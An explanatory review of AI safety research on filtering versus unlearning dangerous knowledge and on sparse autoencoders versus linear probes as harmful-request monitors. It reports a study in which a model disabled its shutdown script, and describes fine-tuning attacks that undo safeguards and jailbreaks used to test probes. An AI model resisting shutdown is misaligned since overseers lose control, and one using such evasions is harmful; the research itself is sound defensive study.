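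The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. It is still unknown how much data an attacker would need, or of what quality.

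### Leaving out single tokens

Removing whole documents is crude, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Models can also learn from fragments, as when GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Partly for this reason, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They too cite the failure of unlearning, writing that current methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning and that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

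Researchers tested two ways of filtering unwanted tokens during training. In loss masking, the model reads the tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them. This takes away more knowledge but leaves gaps in the text.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show any real skill with weapons, so the experiments used medicine in place of the dangerous subject and biology in place of the closely related knowledge worth keeping. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but they kept their general knowledge and got only slightly worse at biology.

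Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. At the largest size, token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU, but document filtering took 1.5 times as much. The 1.5-fold figure is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two studies compared filtering with different defences, on different subjects and with different tests. The size of filtering's lead over unlearning seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

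Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens about a subject from the training data made it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about that subject. After the same refusal training, these models refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. Models trained on filtered documents did worse and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

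### Suppressing the knowledge during pretraining

A model trained on filtered data can still piece the subject together from whatever the filter missed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with unlearning by adding active suppression. They cite the brittleness of unlearning after pretraining and the better record of filtering.

They first ranked web documents by medical content and removed the most medical ones, up to 20% of all tokens. The model then trained on the remaining text, but after every 50 ordinary steps it took one step on the most medical of the removed documents with the training reversed, so that it got worse at predicting them. Unlearning by gradient difference also reverses training on the forget set, but after the model has learned the material.

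Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens of PubMed, a public archive of medical papers, each model needed before it predicted new PubMed text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. These are the results for models with about one billion weights:

| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Compared with document filtering | Change in loss on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× | −0.02 |
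| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× | +0.06 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× | +0.06 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million | 20× | +0.01 |

The last column is relative to the unfiltered model, and a higher loss means worse predictions. At this size, DETER was the hardest to undo and reduced general ability less than RMU or token filtering did. Its advantage grew with model size, from about three times the resistance of filtering at 113 million weights to 20 times at one billion.

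One of their side experiments had a result similar to RMU's. The program that adjusts the weights keeps a running record of recent changes. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, the finished model looked much worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. With separate records, the initial damage was smaller, and the model resisted fine-tuning about as well or better.

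Still, every method in the table failed quickly. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data, and medical papers are free to download. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that their results may not extend to larger models or to hazardous subjects. Their method's advantage also shrinks on a more practical measure, medical exam questions. The suppressed model scored below the document-filtered one through the end of a longer attack, but by then it scored no lower than the token-filtered one.

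The 0.10 million tokens for document filtering and the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood aren't directly comparable, because the tests measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted medical prose. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up the style of such papers, probably well before it knows much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model was also small and had learned mostly from general educational web pages, so its performance was a low target. Neither number is a general estimate of how much protection filtering gives.

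It is also unclear whether filtering becomes harder or easier to undo as models grow. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo plain document filtering fell slightly with model size, from 0.13 to 0.10 million. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering became harder to undo with size in models trained on protein sequences instead of text, with viral proteins removed from the data. Developers usually release these specialised biological models with public weights, so the question matters in practice for them.

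### Repairing unlearning

All of these methods require training a model from scratch with labelled data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a way to make unlearning last. They started from the same problem, that a few steps of fine-tuning reverse current unlearning methods, and first asked whether better unlearning could ever fix it.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only, to represent the ideal result of unlearning Korean. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. They got the same result with arithmetic, using multiplication and division as the unwanted skill. An unlearning method that only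 shapes a model's outputs can therefore produce exactly the outputs it aims for and still leave the skill in the weights.

Lee and colleagues also trained a blank model, with random weights, to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and companies already use it to make cheaper models. They then had a blank model copy one that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The copy picked up the useful abilities but not most of those that unlearning had only hidden, and in some cases it resisted relearning nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

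Distilling into a blank model costs about as much as training a new one, so they developed a cheaper variant called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model instead of starting afresh:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

Here θ_unlearned is the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the unlearned weights to replace with noise. The weights are unchanged at α = 0 and are only noise at α = 1. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned one until its useful abilities return. Higher values of α took more computing power and made the model more resistant to relearning. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, but used 60 to 80% of the computing power and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

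Those figures come from the toy languages and arithmetic. On the WMDP questions, UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, an existing model of about two billion weights, but the model's score on general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame too little retraining, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining. This is plausible, but they have not tested it at full scale. Distillation also copies the flaws of the model it starts from. RMU left the arithmetic model with more of the unwanted skill and less of the useful one than another method did, and the model distilled from it resisted relearning less well.

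### What filtering cannot do

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and found that the filtered models did well when given the passage containing each answer. Circuit breaking, which had failed against fine-tuning, helped here because it disrupts a model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering protected against either attack alone, but no defence held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the passages.

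How much this matters depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker with a search tool could read the same documents without the model. But a model can give a novice real help by explaining a difficult paper, and filtering does not prevent that.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes found their models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or compliant without precise information, whereas details about a virus come from a small number of documents. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction, and add that filtering has done poorly on narrow scientific topics. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate dangerous skills from useful ones when they overlap, as in attacking and defending computer networks.

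When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively and training larger models, with some loss of general ability. They also warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they suspect that the outcome depends on implementation details.

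O'Brien and colleagues also report a negative result. They thought that teaching a model false biology might protect it better than omitting the subject, so they had another model rewrite the forget set with errors and mixed the result into the last stage of pretraining. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

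### Did developers change what they do?

The researchers behind these methods openly cite the failure of unlearning, so its influence on research is clear. The evidence that it influenced companies is weaker, partly because developers were already filtering adult and toxic material out of training data. *Deep Ignorance* lists several leading companies that had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

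The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how far ordinary practice can be from the research. Beam's developers removed duplicates, personal data and adult content before training, citing memorisation and integrity, and left filters aimed at individual harms to future work.

Official and semi-official advice has changed mostly on evaluation. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote guidance for the social enterprise Concordia AI together with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. They recommend that developers of open models treat lower levels of dangerous capability as a warning sign before release, since they can't rely on controls afterwards. They reason that users can remove any kind of safeguard, which applies to refusal training as much as to unlearning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety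 Research Priorities* still calls for research on durable ways to remove dangerous knowledge, so unlearning remains a goal despite the loss of confidence in current methods.

The UK AI Security Institute is the public body most visibly involved in the change of direction. Its researchers helped write *Deep Ignorance* and the list of open problems by Casper and colleagues, which puts training data first and treats tamper-resistant unlearning as an additional defence. Neither paper commits the institute or any company to a policy.

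## Do sparse autoencoder features beat simple probes?

Filtering and unlearning aim to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. A company that runs its own model can also read the model's activations and flag requests that look harmful. Linear probes do this with little compute. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed likely to do it better because they split an activation into parts that people can understand.

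Early results raised these hopes. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) extracted many understandable concepts from a one-layer language model, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) showed that the method also works on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. But nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers could not check an SAE's dictionary against the right answers and relied on proxy metrics, such as how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations. From 2024, several groups tested instead whether SAEs outperform simpler tools on practical tasks.

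### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The model could do this by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, which causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are present at once. An activation would then be a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. An SAE tries to recover these directions and their strengths.

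It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, which has one number for each latent in the dictionary, and most of these numbers are zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents to rebuild the activation as x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec hold learned weights, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The biases b_enc and b_dec are learned numbers that shift the results up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts all of these to make a loss as small as possible over many activations:

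L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by λ, so each active latent increases the loss.

A toy example shows the effect. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the dictionary has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation is x = (3, 4), and λ is 0.2. The encoder multiplies x by each direction and adds a bias, here −5 for latents 1 and 2 and −0.1 for latent 3:

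- Latent 1: 3 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0
- Latent 2: 4 − 5 = −1, which becomes 0
- Latent 3: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 = 4.9

The decoder has no bias, so it returns 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92). The squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.98, so the loss is 0.99. Latents 1 and 2 could have rebuilt the activation perfectly with values of 3 and 4, but the penalty would then have been 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so training favours the single latent. Training also favours a value slightly too low, an effect researchers call shrinkage, because setting latent 3 to exactly 5 would remove the error but raise the loss to 1.0.

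Real dictionaries are much larger. The SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) have 73,728 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers. Some newer designs drop the sparsity penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest latents. In every design, training aims for accurate, sparse reconstruction and takes no account of what the latents mean. The labels come later, usually from a language model that reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a short description.

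### Dense and sparse probes

A linear probe works directly on the activation. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a bias, and converts the total into a probability. With weights of 0.2 and 0.9 and a bias of −3, the activation (3, 4) gives 0.6 + 3.6 − 3 = 1.2, or a probability of about 77%. A program learns the weights from examples people have labelled, such as harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers call such a probe dense because it uses every number in the activation.

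A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier trained on only k SAE latents. To choose them, the researcher runs the activations through the SAE's encoder, compares each latent's average value on harmful and harmless examples, and keeps the k latents with the largest difference. With k = 1, the probe is a single latent with a threshold.

Researchers expected sparse probes to cope better with unfamiliar data. Given enough data to make noise easy to ignore, a probe can learn both the true signal and spurious correlations, which are patterns that accompany the right answer only in the training examples. For instance, if most harmful prompts in the training set end with a full stop, a probe may learn to detect full stops. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can exploit many faint patterns of this kind. A probe with only five or ten latents has to rely on the most important concepts, and if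 harmful intent is a combination of a few simple ideas such as danger and violence, those concepts should be the right ones.

### The harmful-intent experiment

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, published a test of this argument. They tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a task where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. The label depends on the prompt, not the model's response, so a harmful request still counts as harmful when a jailbreak succeeds.

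The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a collection made for testing safeguards, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Four jailbreaks, including role-play instructions and a string found by the GCG search, disguised some of the harmful prompts. Some innocent requests included alarming text, for example to ask how many words it contained. A probe that reacts only to alarming words would misclassify these requests.

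The out-of-distribution test used other prompt collections and disguises. The jailbreaks were a role-play called "evil confidant" and a prompt by Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker. The innocent requests were to repeat the text in capitals or find synonyms for its key words. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

Smith and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.0. The linear probe reached 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution, where it misranked roughly one pair in a thousand. The team had expected such a subtle property to be harder to detect.

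Probes with a single latent did much worse than the dense probe and could not even fit the training set. With more latents, the sparse probes caught up on familiar data. Smith and colleagues put the number needed at about 20 in their summary, but in their detailed results they report that 5 or more largely closed the gap, though a small one generally remained. On unfamiliar prompts, the sparse probes did distinctly worse than the dense one, the opposite of the prediction.

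The SAEs might have been poorly suited to chat. They came from Gemma Scope, a set Google DeepMind had released, and had been trained on web text formatted to look like user prompts, not on real conversations. So the team fine-tuned them on chats and also trained new ones from scratch. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. Replacing some of the latents during fine-tuning, or adding the probe's own training prompts, made no clear difference.

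In another control, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation. This probe could use the whole reconstruction, so it wasn't limited by the selection of too few latents. It still did worse than the probe on the original activations, by 0.0018 on familiar test data and 0.048 out of distribution. If these are AUROC figures, as in the rest of the experiment, a gap of 0.048 means it ranked about five fewer pairs correctly in every hundred. With the fine-tuned SAE, the out-of-distribution gap was 0.039. The SAE had therefore lost information about harmful intent, which made little difference until the prompts changed.

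The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for telling the two kinds of prompt apart was active on question marks. Some of the harmless prompts were questions, whereas all the harmful ones were instructions. The team removed this and similar formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe was therefore trained on data that the SAE had helped to clean, and it would probably have picked up some of the same flaws otherwise. This tilts the comparison somewhat in the probe's favour, although Smith and colleagues think they might have found the flaws by other means.

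They called the result disheartening but not enough on its own to justify moving staff away from SAEs, and made that move after other groups reported similar failures. The result covers one task on one family of models, so it is weak evidence about other tasks and models.

### A test on 113 datasets

The broadest of the other studies addresses this weakness. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the tasks on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

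Trying dozens of SAEs and reporting the best test score can make SAEs look good by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner choosing from a set of methods, which they called a quiver of arrows. For each task, the practitioner trains five kinds of ordinary probe, picks the one with the best validation score, and only then sees its test score. When the researchers added SAE probes to the set, these had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the average because a method may score best on a small validation set by chance and then do worse on the test.

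This result was unsurprising with plenty of balanced data, because SAEs should help most when data are poor. The team therefore also trained probes on as few as two examples, on sets where one answer made up as little as 5% of the examples, and on sets with up to half the labels randomly flipped. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any level of difficulty.

Sparse autoencoder latents also did badly on shifted data. One task was to say whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on the same measure DeepMind used, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They checked translations of the phrase in 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English one and not active at all on the French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was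 too broad. Removing latents that looked irrelevant improved results on some shifted tasks, but by much less than the shift had reduced them. This suggests the main problem was that the latents themselves did not carry over, rather than spurious correlations.

The study also found that SAEs can help find flaws in data, but that linear probes can too. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent's predictions differed from many of the labels and were often right. Three language models, voting on 1,000 of the sentences, judged about a quarter of the labels wrong. On the wrongly labelled examples, the latent was more accurate than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels. But a linear probe could also point to the suspicious sentences, and one exposed a punctuation flaw in a different dataset. SAEs keep some advantage here, partly because it is convenient that descriptions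 of their latents already exist. An SAE can also point to several separate patterns, while a linear probe has only one direction to inspect.

### The contrary finding on biological weapons

Anthropic researchers had reported better results for SAEs in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise prompts about bioweapons. Classifiers built on SAE latents beat those built on raw activations on every machine-written test set. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary characters), the SAE classifiers scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifiers 0.90. DeepMind did not find this out-of-distribution advantage. The raw-activation classifiers did slightly better on the "human" test set, and the researchers asked readers to treat the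 work as preliminary.

Their classifiers differed in two ways. They trained the SAEs on extra biology text, which gave the dictionary more detail on the subject. They also used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas many studies use only its value at the last token. This lets a classifier detect a dangerous detail in the middle of a long message.

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair to the raw activations. Bricken and colleagues took the highest value across the prompt for each SAE latent and each number in the raw activations, but a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its highest value is not informative. A better baseline is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token when averaging the activations. On a sample of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, taking the highest latent values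 raised the share of tasks that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. Adding attention probes to the baselines reduced it to 8.7%.

Most of the apparent advantage probably came from a weak baseline, though not necessarily all of it. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have the bioweapons data, and nobody ran an attention probe on the translated prompts, where the gap was largest. Their French example suggests that latents can be worse at generalizing across languages, but it concerns one narrow latent in an SAE trained on general text.

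Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier only on the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. It did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the raw activations, which fits DeepMind's control. The team suspects shrinkage, which would leave a small remnant of every concept in the residual.

### Steering and unlearning with latents

A latent's direction can also serve as a steering vector. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this use of SAEs with about a dozen other methods on two Gemma 2 models. Each test covered 500 concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept, for under $0.00006 each. The simplest of the other methods, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and uses the result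 as a direction.

In the steering test, a model followed ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed its activations toward a concept. A second language model gave each response separate scores from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. In the detection test, difference-in-means was among the best methods. SAEs were not competitive on either test, even though the concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope's SAE latents.

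Those labels may have been part of the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with a score of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reran the benchmark with a better procedure for choosing and labelling latents. The SAEs then came close to matching LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal. Their procedure is supervised, so the result depends on outside guidance that SAE training was meant to do without.

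Choosing latents is hard partly because an interpretable latent may not be good for steering. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared how 90 trained SAEs ranked on interpretability and on steering. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in roughly 65% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The researchers then selected latents by how much each one changes the model's prediction of the next word. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier criterion of its kind, and among the selected latents the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared.

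In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to use sparse autoencoder latents to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from models. They used the WMDP questions from the unlearning debate, keeping only those a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, because a correct answer in one order may be a guess. This left 172 of the 1,273 questions for their first model, Gemma 2B.

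One latent in that model was active on text about natural selection and mutation. When the researchers set it to zero, the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats correctly with more than 99% probability, so removing the latent's contribution did not remove the knowledge. When they instead forced the latent to about −20 wherever it was active, the model gave a wrong answer with the same confidence.

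To affect many questions at once, Farrell and colleagues did the same with 10 to 50 latents in a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, and compared the result with RMU. At similar levels of unlearning, the SAE method did more damage to accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice subjects but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. They concluded that its side effects were similar to RMU's or larger. The method changes only activations, so the weights still contained the knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* reports better results with a conditional version of the method, which also leaves the knowledge in the weights.

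The researchers also tested whether the latents' meanings mattered. They used the biology latents only to detect biology, then pushed the activations in random directions. In Gemma-2-2B unlearning became much weaker, so the latents' own directions contributed to the effect. In Gemma 2B random directions worked just as well, which suggests that the intervention there mostly added noise, as RMU's largely does.

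### Random SAEs and invented data

All these comparisons judge an SAE by its use for something else. In 2026, several groups checked the older proxy metrics by applying them to SAEs that could not have learned much. Korznikov and colleagues set parts of an SAE to random values and restricted how far training could change them. They then compared these SAEs with fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
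|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations that the SAE rebuilds | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of sparse probes | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To test interpretability, a second language model uses each latent's description to predict which of 100 texts activate that latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

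The random baseline in these headline figures was only partly random. In the version that came closest to the trained SAEs, each latent's direction started at random but could turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, and the encoder trained freely. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions or the encoder completely, the share of variation reconstructed and the editing scores both fell to about 0.6, so training does contribute to these results. But sparse probes did nearly as well even with frozen parts. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, so a good probing score is weak evidence that the dictionary has found the model's own concepts.

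*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, published the same year, applied a similar check to the language model itself. In many settings, SAEs trained on the activations of models with random weights, which have learned nothing, scored about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs trained on the activations of trained models, so a high score on these measures doesn't show that the latents describe anything the model has learned.

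Reconstruction scores can also mislead because the activations of many models contain a few unusually large values, as Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. These values put almost all the variation along a single direction, so an SAE that reconstructs that direction gets an excellent score however badly it reconstructs the rest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs captured 99.96% of the variation overall but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction. The large values also distort the ranking of important latents, but training the SAE without that direction and adding it back afterwards largely corrects this. The Gemma 2 models, which Google DeepMind and most of the other groups used for their tests, are much less affected, so the problem probably does not explain the weak results there.

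The remaining option is to test SAEs on synthetic activations, whose true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 they had chosen. In the version meant to resemble real models, where some concepts are common and most are rare, all four SAE designs reconstructed the data about equally well. But three found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth found 43%.

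Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic version with 16,384 concepts, some of which tend to appear together and some of which are special cases of others, as golden retrievers are of dogs. They matched each latent with the concept it fit best and measured how well it detected that concept by F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. The best sparse autoencoder design scored about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the correct labels scored 0.974.

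### Why sparse probes lost

Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for their result, each involving either a faulty SAE or a concept that isn't simple. They also wonder whether SAEs suit the task.

The evidence that current SAEs are faulty is the most direct. Their reconstructions lose information about harmful intent, and the "living room" latent recognised an English phrase instead of an idea. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs also fell short on synthetic data in which every concept is a direction by design, so that failure can't be explained by concepts not being stored as directions. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, which makes some mixing of concepts unavoidable, but they argue that real SAEs face the same shortage. These faults may be fixable, but progress was slow. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October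 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in probing.

Harmful intent may also not be a simple concept. What counts as harmful depends on the people who wrote the labels, and a model might represent it as a blend of many small cues. A linear probe can learn the blend, but a sparse probe would need most of the cues, so it would do worse even with a perfect SAE. Two findings suggest this explanation. Single latents failed to fit the training data, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes did better on simple tasks where one latent fitted closely. However, the linear probe generalized almost perfectly to new prompts, which should be hard for any probe if the concept is vague and subjective.

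The comparison may also favor linear probes too much. The linear probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement, and it was trained on thousands of labelled examples of exactly the property in question. SAEs learn without labels, so they should be most useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the question marks in DeepMind's data. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that a dictionary of a model's true concepts might offer only a mild advantage.

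Smith and colleagues guess that several causes contributed. The 2026 results strengthen the case that the SAEs themselves are partly at fault, but they come from invented data made of simple concepts, so they can't show how much of the gap DeepMind found came from a concept that isn't simple. To separate the causes, researchers would need a trained model whose true concepts they already know. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest starting with small models trained on board games.

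## Was it right to move effort away from sparse autoencoders?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The experiment on harmful intent was only one of its reasons. Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result should change opinions much, because nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs. A run of failures persuaded them. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no reliable benefit in probing, Farrell and colleagues had found no advantage in unlearning, and Wu and colleagues had found none in steering. The few successes with a clear comparison mostly involved simple concepts, such as whether a piece of text is a regular expression (a code for matching patterns in text). Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing uses should not be so hard to find.

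To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks SAEs are equally likely to be a major advance or a minor one. Suppose also that SAEs would lose to the baseline on half the tasks people try if they were a major advance, and on 90% if they were a minor one. After one loss, the probability that SAEs are a major advance is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. After four independent losses, it is 0.5⁴ / (0.5⁴ + 0.9⁴), or about 9%.

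The four real results were not independent. Members of the DeepMind team also worked on the probing and unlearning studies, and all four groups relied mainly on Gemma models, so one flaw in those models' SAEs could have caused several of the losses. With these numbers, the right figure would be between 9% and 36%.

The team kept SAEs as a tool and said others should keep studying them. It said it would return to SAE research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if someone made real progress on the method's known flaws. It turned to other subjects, including models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive.

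### Better scores, little learned

Google DeepMind criticized its own SAE work more harshly in its December 2025 strategy statement. The team had hoped SAEs would give a readable description of any activation. During 2024 it judged new designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, and the designs improved on that measure. But nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, or how much a somewhat smaller error would help. The team felt it had learned little about its original question in the first six months, and it now regards its choice of measure as a significant tactical error.

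Other groups also came to doubt this measure. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post accompanying the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, warns that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. It also describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline, and then the advantage disappeared. The clearest evidence against relying on reconstruction came later, when Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data. The SAEs missed most of the true directions but still accounted for about 71% of the variation.

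The usual interpretability score was also flawed. Smith and colleagues point out that it averages over randomly chosen latents, so a latent that is always active counts no more than one that is almost never active. A dictionary with 99 clear latents, each active on 1% of tokens, and one meaningless latent active on half of them would score 99% on the plain average. Weighting each latent by how often it is active lowers the score to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.5), or about 66%.

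### The pragmatic programme

In the December statement, the team turned these lessons into a general method it calls pragmatic interpretability. A project should start from an intermediate goal on the way to safe advanced AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them. The researchers then choose a proxy task, which they can measure on today's models to track progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, and they may explore freely for about two weeks before they have to find a task that confirms their insight.

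The team's study of models that resist shutdown is an example of this method. A model solving maths problems in a computer terminal was told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem too early. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to let the shutdown happen. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations. This explanation may not cover every model, since the research organisation Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted despite the clearer instruction.

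### Probes in Gemini

Smith and colleagues had also noticed how well linear probes did, and suggested using them as monitors for commercial models because they need little compute. Four of them then worked on such monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Cyberattack requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble the ordinary work of people who defend computer networks.

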